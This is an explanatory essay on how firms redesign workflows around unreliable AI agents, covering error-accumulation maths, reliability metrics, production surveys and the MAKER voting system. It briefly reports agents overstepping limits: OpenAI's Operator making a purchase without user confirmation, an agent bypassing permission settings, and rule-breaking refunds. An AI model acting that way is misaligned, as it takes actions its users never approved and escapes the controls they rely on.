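# Redesigning workflows and environments around unreliable AI agents

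## Reliability tails and four ways to design around them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools. A chatbot can tell a traveller how to cancel a flight, while an agent with access to the airline's booking system can look up the reservation, read the fare rules, cancel the ticket and issue the refund. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, memory, limits and checks.

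Agents usually handle the common cases of such work well, but a reliability tail of rare, varied failures remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Both systems had looked capable before release.

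A firm in this position can wait for better models, but many firms change the work around the agent instead. The failures may then disappear, shift to other people, or continue unnoticed. Which of these happens matters to anyone who relies on the system. It also affects the AI safety argument that a model with dangerous skills is less dangerous while it cannot carry out long tasks without help.

### How errors accumulate over a run

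Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time and a 69-step task about half the time. To complete the 50-step task 99% of the time, it would have to get about 99.98% of its steps right.

Now add a checkpoint, a point where a person, a test or another program must pass the agent's work before it goes on. Let one follow every step, and let it catch and correct a share c of the errors. An error gets through only if the agent makes it and the checkpoint misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The whole task therefore succeeds with probability

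[1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n

If the checkpoint catches 90% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and success over 50 steps rises to about 95%.

| Steps in the task | No checkpoint (99% per step) | Checkpoint after every step that corrects 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

The gain is large, but the formula assumes that errors are independent. When errors share a cause, such as an agent misreading the request at the start, they concentrate in a few bad runs, and more runs are error-free than p^n predicts. But correlated failure also makes the usual remedies less effective. Running the agent again helps little if it misreads the request again, and voting among several answers helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

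Shared errors also make checkpoints less effective. Suppose the checker is a second copy of the same model, and half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that both copies share. If the checker misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% overall, and the chance of completing 50 steps successfully is about 76%.

The formula also assumes that the check never fails, but reviewers sometimes "correct" work that was right. If the checkpoint in the example spoiled one in every 200 good steps, success would drop from 95% to about 74%, and the checkpoint would cause most of the failures.

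A checkpoint also does not have to follow every step. A single one at the end, if it could catch and repair 90% of the failed runs, would bring success to about 96%. But the repair may mean redoing the whole run, and it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already paid. Where a checkpoint belongs depends a good deal on which steps cannot be undone.

### Reliability as distinct from average success

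Most agent benchmarks report average success over one attempt per task. Two agents that both score 60% on such a benchmark can differ in how consistently they solve each task. One might solve the same 60% of tasks on every attempt, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try each task five times, the first solves 60% of the tasks all five times and the rest never. The second solves about 99% of the tasks at least once, but only about 8% all five times.

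Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability directly by success on every repeated run. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is substantial for every model on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

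In that study, Rabanser and colleagues looked at more than repeated runs. They surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge their equipment, identified four dimensions of reliability, and defined twelve metrics for them.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For each task, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded, p̂, and compute (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the metric measures predictability separately from skill. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's actions, their order, and the cost of each run.

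Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers measure robustness by dividing accuracy under a disturbance (a tool that times out, a database that returns its fields in a new order, a reworded instruction) by accuracy without it.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it calls 80% certain. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it will get right than to those it will get wrong. An agent that answers "70%" to everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

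Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how bad the consequences are. The score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score 0.99.

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction,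 tool faults injected with a probability of 20%, and altered data formats.

Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's tighter structure may make consistent behaviour easier, though they do not rule out other explanations. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, yet several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when the instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest models broke the rules much less often, with incorrect charges and refunds the most common violation.

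These results have several limitations. Twenty-six tasks is a small set, so each task counts for almost four percentage points. The study used one harness per benchmark, and another might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the results look better than they would in deployment, where the highest accuracy may require some randomness. I would put more weight on the uneven progress than on the size of the overall gap, which depends on how one averages the metrics.

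A model that is always right is always consistent, so one could also object that better models will bring reliability with them. Rabanser and colleagues grant this for perfect accuracy but reply that agents are far from it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines agents closer to that limit. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research, the mean pass rate was 93%, so high that accuracy hardly separates one agent from another. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, which supports the objection, but the agents' mean stated confidence was only 32.1%. A firm that sent every low-confidence answer to a person would probably have paid people to check a great deal of correct work. Khanal (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested 10 models on long tasks and likewise concluded that reliability needs to be measured alongside capability.

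Averages also hide how severe failures are. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), severity in agents is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, it adds two dimensions, which are whether people can recover from what the agent did and whether they can govern it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore keeps the metrics separate instead of blending them into one score, and requires testers to set the minimum acceptable result for each before the runs start.

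How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reads its output before acting on it, but unacceptable if it acts on its own.

### The four adaptations

Firms that deploy agents often combine several changes to the work, and most of these changes are of four types. Each type affects a different part of the calculation above.

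Narrowing an agent's task scope, the set of things it may do in one run, reduces the number of steps. For example, an agent might sort incoming invoices by supplier but not pay them. Checkpoints increase the share of errors that get corrected, as when a coding agent's change enters the shared codebase only after the tests pass. An agent-friendly interface, which is a tool, file layout or programming interface designed for AI agents instead of people, raises the per-step success rate. For instance, a command can return a customer's orders as a short labelled list so that the agent doesn't have to navigate a web page full of menus. A restricted operating domain keeps the agent out of conditions where the per-step success rate is low, as when a delivery robot runs on only one campus and in dry weather.

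Task scope and operating domain overlap, but scope concerns what the agent does and domain concerns the conditions in which it does it. The campus robot could carry parcels, lunches or library books without leaving its domain.

None of the four comes free. Somebody still has to pay the invoices, write the tests and deliver in the rain.

### Older versions of the idea

Engineers were adapting environments to suit limited machines long before AI agents existed. In 2014 the economist David Autor discussed this practice as "environmental control". He started from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Much of what people do well depends on rules they cannot state, so programmers cannot write those rules down. Autor saw two ways around this problem: machine learning, in which the computer infers the rules from examples, and environmental control, in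 which engineers simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs the rules.

Autor's warehouse example is Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Its robots cannot pick a toothbrush off a shelf, so they carry whole shelving units across a level floor to human workers, who do the picking. Paved roads are an older example, since cars barely work without them. Autor put Google's self-driving car of the time in the same category. It drove by comparing its sensor data with a detailed map prepared in advance, and a person had to take over in situations such as an unexpected detour.

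A reply to Autor published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that he treated environmental control and machine learning as separate routes. Engineers can simplify an environment, gather data in it, and use that data to train machines that work better there. AI agents support the objection in a slightly different way. Machine learning produced the models, and firms now add environmental control because learning alone has not made the models dependable.

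In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued more broadly that people had begun to envelop the world. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. A dishwasher's envelope is the closed box it works in, and factories build envelopes around their machines. Floridi wrote that if driverless vehicles were getting around with less trouble, it was because their surroundings increasingly suited them, not because the machines had become intelligent. He also saw a risk that people would end up adjusting to the technology because nothing else would make it work. In a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, he pointed to financial markets and online commerce, where all the relevant data are already machine-readable and programs can act on them in fractions of a second. Software agents work in similar surroundings, which is why firms can reshape those surroundings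 much more cheaply than roads.

Floridi used envelopment to explain when machines succeed, and Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned it into a test of when people should accept them. He argues that nobody needs to know how an algorithm reaches its decisions if the machine sits inside a suitable envelope, but that building one requires knowledge of the machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, passes easily because its output is always a legal move, even though its inner workings are opaque. A driverless car on ordinary roads fails, in his view, because its inputs are anything that might happen on a road and its outputs can kill. Robbins considers it unethical to deploy a machine whose envelope is too hard to build.

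By this standard, an AI agent that reads free text or the open web looks closer to the car, because nobody can list all its possible inputs. For such machines, Robbins proposes restricting the outputs until the input no longer matters, which for an agent means limiting what its tools can do. His paper set general-purpose AI aside as a distant prospect, but agents that take on many kinds of tasks with open-ended inputs have since arrived. Any envelope they have must come from the harness and the workplace.

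Rabanser and colleagues identify the same gap from an engineering perspective. Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that agents do not yet have an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of tasks or a stated set of conditions. Giving an agent a narrow scope and a restricted operating domain helps define all three.

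### Removed, moved and hidden failures

An adaptation can make an agent look better without making anyone better off, so it helps to sort what happens to each failure.

A design removes a failure if it makes the failure impossible, or if something catches and corrects it. AlphaGo, for example, cannot make an illegal move. If a booking system rejects any refund larger than the fare and returns the request to the agent to fix, it removes oversized refunds, but not refunds to the wrong customer.

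A failure is moved if someone else now bears it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. In effect, the airline relied on the customer to catch the chatbot's errors without telling him. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages, which moved the cost back to the airline. Moving a failure can be reasonable, as when a doubtful case goes to a trained reviewer with time to look at it, provided the reviewer's work counts as part of the cost.

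A failure is hidden if it remains but nobody has met or measured it. An agent might get through a three-month pilot in which every customer happens to write dates the same way, then break in the fourth month when someone writes them differently. The rewording tests by Rabanser and colleagues show how this can happen. Most of the leading models handled rephrased requests well on τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible, but several did much worse when requests were rephrased on GAIA. An agent that seems robust in a tightly constrained job may therefore prove fragile in a looser one. Narrowing the job removes the weakness only if something actually keeps the agent inside the narrow job. Otherwise, the weakness is only hidden.

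If an agent has completed 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. For a service that handles 100,000 requests a year, that could mean about 300 failures. This estimate holds only if the new requests resemble the old ones.

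## How firms constrain the agents they deploy

Companies rarely publish how they build the agents they run, so outsiders mostly depend on what the builders tell them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked builders about their agents in unusual technical detail. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described agents in production or pilot use.

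The 20 teams used agents for insurance claims, phone calls, biomedical research, software maintenance and other jobs. Fourteen of the systems were in full production and six were in pilots. Two to five researchers with no ties to the company ran each interview, and at least three people coded the notes independently. The survey reached people through events at UC Berkeley, an online course, a practitioners' meetup and social media.

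The sample consists of people the researchers could reach and whose employers let them talk. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The main results leave out abandoned projects, so they show which constraints successful teams chose but not whether those constraints helped them succeed. Teams that gave up may have tried the same ones.

Every survey question was optional, and some of the best-known figures come from a few dozen answers.

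| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Team has no benchmark set for its agent | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a person | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent runs at most four steps before it needs a person | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
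| Another AI model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| "Core technical performance" is the hardest challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |

With so few answers, the margin of error from chance alone runs from roughly 56% to 80% for the 68% figure and from 20% to 56% for the 38% figure. Respondents could tick several ways of checking outputs, so the 74% means that most teams include human checks, not that they depend mainly on them. "Core technical performance" covers speed, scalability and computing resources as well as reliability. Pan and colleagues offer their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

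### Why unreliable agents are in use anyway

Pan and colleagues call it a paradox that so many agents are already in use if reliability is the main obstacle to building them. They argue that teams reach production by restricting what the agent does and where it does it, without first making the agent itself reliable.

The limit on steps is the simplest example. It creates a checkpoint but doesn't make any single step more likely to succeed. If a person checks the work after every ten steps of a long task, the agent will still make about as many errors, but the person has a chance to catch each one before the next ten steps build on it.

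How often this happens in practice is less clear than the 68% suggests. The survey question was about how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user, and a user can give input without checking anything, for example by choosing between two addresses. Interviewees also attributed their limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and the time each extra step takes.

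Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One built an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom inside each stage but cannot add, drop or reorder stages. Rabanser and colleagues observed in repeated runs that agents chose similar actions but in a different order each time. Fixing the order prevents that failure, but it does not stop the agent from misreading a patient's record during the medical necessity review.

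Six teams made their agents read-only. In one case the agent diagnoses faults in a live online service, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. The agent cannot break the service, but a wrong diagnosis wastes the engineer's time and can do more harm if the engineer acts on it. Read-only access also does little for confidentiality, because an agent can show a file to the wrong person without changing anything. Of the surveyed systems whose builders answered the question, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

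Three teams let their agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system. One agent converts old code to run on a newer version of Spark, a data-processing program. It writes and tests its changes in the sandbox, and the code moves to the real system only after passing automatic checks, though mistakes that the checks cannot detect still get through. This was the only one of the 20 agents that could explore without a fixed workflow, probably because the sandbox contains mistakes made while exploring and the results can be checked automatically.

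Another team put its own software layer, known as a wrapper, between the agent and the production tools. The agent can call only the functions in the wrapper and never sees how the tools behind it work. It can still misuse those functions, for example by calling one with the wrong customer's number.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, so that an employee who cannot open the payroll files cannot get them through the agent. The team reported that this was hard to maintain, because the agent could bypass the settings when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. If a team assumes that a constraint like this works, it is riskier than one the team knows is missing, because the failure stays hidden until somebody receives a document they should not have.

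Several teams also released their agents to their own employees first, since colleagues can spot mistakes and engineers can step in. Of the surveyed agents, 52% served employees and 40% served outside customers. Internal release is often only a first stage, though. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that served outside business customers. Those agents had tighter workflows, with retrieval limited to chosen document stores and human approval at critical steps.

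Customer-facing agents also tended to have long written instructions, some of more than 10,000 tokens (very roughly 7,500 words), as teams added policies and exceptions over time. These instructions constrain an agent less reliably than a limit built into a tool, because the model may not follow them.

### Why a newer model can break the system

A team usually fits its constraints to one model. It writes instructions to correct that model's habits, builds the harness around how the model requests tools and formats answers, and collects test cases from the model's mistakes. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model could break a workflow tuned to an older one, even if the newer model was more capable in general. For this reason, one team whose agents assist with software development from start to finish kept older models running beside the new ones.

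If the old model often skipped the last step of a refund procedure, the team might have added a reminder to make sure the refund had gone out. A new model that completes every step might issue the refund, then follow the reminder and issue it again.

The same problem helps explain why 14 of the 20 teams used models without further training on their own data. Interviewees said that such training took a lot of work and that they had to repeat it when the underlying model changed. Rewriting a model's instructions takes less work than retraining it.

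Upgrades can also expose customers to failures. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. These teams may learn that an upgrade has made their agent worse only after some users have used it.

### Have the constraints loosened?

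Models have improved since Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, so their ten-step figure may already be out of date. That depends on why teams set such limits. The limits should loosen as models improve if the models were too weak to go further, but better models will help less if people cannot easily check long runs.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) favours the first explanation. Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which built the test environment they used, a simulated online shop for computer parts. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks with no step limit and no human help, and in December 2025 the best model failed about 40% of them. In one task, three models searched for graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database spelled the name "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did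 not carry them. Ritchie and colleagues concluded that the short runs in production reflected real limits on what models could do. That was a reasonable reading of 2025 models, but newer models have replaced them, so the 40% figure should not be treated as current.

Interviews in the software industry point more towards the effort of checking agents' work. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. It rates each company by the highest level it had reached in everyday production work, on a scale from 0 (employees use AI tools on their own initiative) to 5 (agents monitor and repair software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, where AI assists developers. Four were at level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults. One was at level 3, where several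 agents divide up the work under human direction.

Four of the 12 companies had more advanced agents in experiments than in production. One, in a safety-regulated industry, had several agents working together on risk assessments. They broke malfunctions into scenarios, rated the severity of each, and produced a table of requirements. The company kept the system out of production because safety rules require documented limits on how a tool behaves, and it could not document such limits for a system whose output varies from run to run. Another company already used agents to review code in its own programming languages, and its participant said this had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but the company still did not let agents run the whole process.

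At these companies, people still did the final check, which became harder as agents produced more. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate each code review. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues give two reasons for this difficulty. Agents often lack information scattered across a company's documents, and no automatic test can establish that work does what its requesters intended. The second problem would remain even if agents were right more often, because the company would still need to know which results to trust.

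This modestly supports the second explanation. The study covers 12 companies, relies on what participants said rather than on observing their work, and uses levels of adoption that do not translate into numbers of steps. It also concerns software, where compilers and test suites do part of the checking. Work without such tools is probably harder to hand over to agents.

In finance, some specialists are trying to write these constraints down. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes that firms state four things about each agent: how much it does without approval, the operating domain in which it may work (an idea borrowed from automated driving), the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The draft lists 12 classes of action, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving funds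 and creating further agents.

One worked example is an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. It may read case files, query transactions, draft an explanation and recommend a decision. It is not allowed to close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report with a regulator, and an analyst must approve every decision. The claim about the agent covers only payments split up to avoid reporting thresholds and money moved rapidly between accounts. It does not cover cases involving sanctions evasion or trade-based laundering. An agent that continued working on such a case would violate the claim, even if it got the answer right.

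The claim also expires after a month, or earlier if the model, tools or controls change significantly. This addresses the upgrade problem, since the old model's record does not carry over to a new one without new tests. The drafters have not yet tried the scheme on real deployments. Their modest first milestone is for two institutions to be able to describe the same agent in the same words.

The draft also shows that agents' scope is not always narrow. It cites reports from the payments company Stripe, which connects a single internal agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Stripe has also reported merging more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, all after human review. The drafters consider a single claim about such a platform too broad to be meaningful, and propose a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. They also warn that failures could be correlated,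 because one bad tool in the shared catalogue could affect every agent on the platform at once.

### Scaling, redesign and profit

Large firms are using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The rise does not show that agents now run longer without help, because a firm can scale by adding many agents that run briefly under close supervision.

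Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as in 2025. Tinkoff and colleagues classed 92 respondents as "high performers" because they credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and described its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. High performers were also more likely to have rules for when a person must check a model's output.

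About 70 of the 92 high performers (three-quarters) reported redesigning work around AI, as did about 360 of the 1,429 other respondents (a quarter). So only about one in six respondents who reported a redesign were high performers, compared with about one in fifty of those who reported none. Redesign is associated with high returns, but most organisations that redesigned their work have not seen them.

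The direction of cause is also uncertain. Firms that already profit from AI can better afford to rebuild their processes, and the same respondent judged both the redesign and its rewards. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of change. The question covered any redesign prompted by AI, which might mean giving an agent a narrower job or a wider one, or might not involve agents at all.

### Failures that reach customers

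Surveys and interviews are good sources on which constraints teams choose and why, because builders know this best. They are less reliable on failure rates, which builders may not know. Among teams that told Pan and colleagues whether they had compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work, only 39% had done so. Most therefore could not say whether customers now encounter more errors or fewer.

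Some errors also take a long time to appear. The team with the insurance agent learned of mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals, after the mistakes had already affected a patient or a clinic. If the team had completed a survey before then, it would have reported that the agent seemed to work.

Two of the interviewed teams had a procedure that could be used to estimate how often their agents fail. A second model scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers, and experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is needed because the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent and give a wrong answer a high score. The share of sampled answers that the experts reject is an estimate of the error rate among the high-scoring answers that nobody checks. Pan and colleagues describe the procedure but give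 no rates from it, though they plan to audit deployed systems directly.

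## A million-step puzzle solved by splitting it into single moves

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept their agents' runs short. Another option is to keep the task long but have each model call do less. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), from the University of Texas at Austin and the AI lab of the IT services company Cognizant, describes a system called MAKER that completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Each model call chose at most one move.

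### The puzzle and its instructions

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

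Individual moves get no harder as disks are added, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can stay accurate over many moves, which models in 2025 usually could not. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) cites an Apple study in which reasoning models solved small puzzles perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

Every MAKER prompt contains a complete strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the model should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. These two rules solve the puzzle for any even number of disks, and the model needs only the previous move and the current positions to follow them.

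### How MAKER makes one move

MAKER starts a fresh model call for each move. The call receives the rules of the puzzle, the strategy, the previous move and the current positions. It returns the next move and the resulting positions, which are passed to the following call.

MAKER then discards suspicious answers without trying to repair them, a step called red-flagging. It rejects any answer that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format, such as a list of positions with a disk missing. It limits length because long answers often came from a model repeating the same reasoning. In one sample, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it. It found three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and kept reconsidering until it hit the length limit. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1%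 for shorter ones.

MAKER counts the remaining answers as votes and keeps calling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. In the full run k was 3, so MAKER accepted a move if the first three answers agreed. If one of the three differed, the leading answer needed two more votes.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, that all wrong answers are identical, and that calls are independent. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. If every vote in the sequence is swapped, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j. The first probability divided by the second is (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of j. Every sequence that ends correctly has a mirror image that ends wrongly,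 always in this ratio, so

P(vote is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The probability that the whole task succeeds is this value raised to the power of the number of steps. With k = 1, the first answer is accepted, so the formula gives p.

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single answer is right are 99 to 1, and each vote added to the lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Odds that one move is right | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
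|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 0.011 | 99% |

A lead of four costs only about 4.1 calls per move on average, because the votes rarely disagree.

The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model used in MAKER got 0.22% of moves wrong. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99% chance of a perfect run over a million steps, and a lead of four gives about 98% over a billion. Total cost therefore rises only slightly faster than the number of steps.

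This depends on each call making just one move. Votes match only if the whole answers match, and if each move has a 99% chance of being right, a 1,000-move answer is entirely right only about 0.004% of the time. By the researchers' cost formula, calls that make 100 moves each would cost about twice as much in total as single-move calls, and calls that make 1,000 moves each would cost about 17,000 times as much.

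### The model, the cost and the run

The researchers first estimated each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They then calculated the lead it would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run and projected the cost. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* includes these estimates:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
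| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano has the lowest price per token of the proprietary models, but it would have cost 12 times as much as GPT-4.1 mini because it needs so many votes. The small open model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest overall, despite an error rate 16 times that of GPT-4.1 mini. But the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service handled millions of calls more reliably. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled move wrong, so voting could not have corrected its errors.

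With one answer per move, GPT-4.1 mini would have made about 2,300 errors over the full puzzle. With voting and red-flagging, which took at least 3.1 million calls, it finished with none. One success is weak evidence for a 99% success rate, since a system with a 50% chance would also succeed half the time. The vote counts are better evidence because the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially from round to round, as the theory predicts, and a weaker voting rule would also have produced a perfect run.

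Most firms could not calibrate a system this way. The strategy determines every move, so the researchers could compute the right answer to any step before asking a model. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of tasks with known answers.

### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. The result was encouraging, but the sample was too small to rule out such moves. Their true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or some 300 moves in the full puzzle.

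The full run contained repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. If two wrong votes match, the wrong answer is only one vote from winning. Red-flagging reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, which the researchers consider more important than its small effect on the average error rate.

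Step 10,241 came closest to failing and took 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to place disk 2 on disk 13. The researchers published two wrong samples. In both, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 there. Both answers passed the format check because all 20 disks were present. But the model wrote the resulting positions differently in each, so MAKER counted them as two different answers instead of two votes for the same one. A short program that checks moves against the rules would have rejected both. The researchers left such tools out because they wanted to measure what the models could do alone.

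A few hard steps can ruin a long run even if the average error rate barely changes. Suppose p is 0.99 on every move except ten, where it is 0.6. With a required lead of four votes, the chance of a perfect run falls from 99% to about 16%. A larger lead would fix this, because the model is still right more often than wrong on those moves. If p is instead 0.4 on a single move, the chance also falls to about 16%, but a larger lead would lower it further, because extra votes favour the wrong answer.

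Such steps also occur outside puzzles. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had a model judge nine times whether a coding agent's work met each item on a checklist. The model was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the items, and a single call on those items was correct only 10.5% of the time. Nine-vote majorities on those items were wrong by definition, because the paper used the same nine calls to group them, so the worrying figure is the 19.8%.

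Voting also did little for two small models in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026). On 198 hard science problems, it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems, respectively. Voting should have this effect on models that are usually wrong, so the result is a warning about using it on tasks a model cannot yet do.

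The effect of voting on a model can differ from task to task. On Towers of Hanoi, gpt-oss-20B appeared to be the most cost-effective model. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), where models checked the steps of mathematical solutions, majority voting cut its score on one set of altered problems from 76.30% to 32.04%. The researchers attribute the drop to a wrong rule of thumb that the model applied consistently. Voting worked better for another model after they had trained it on the task.

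MAKER's researchers suggest making errors less alike by rewording the prompt or using different models. Later work on harder problems gives reasons for doubt. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the effective number of votes when errors are correlated:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes, and more attempts can never raise this above 3.3. In the study, giving each attempt at competition mathematics a different reasoning strategy did not help.

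Mixing models did not help in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) either. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option, partly because there were few options to choose from. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

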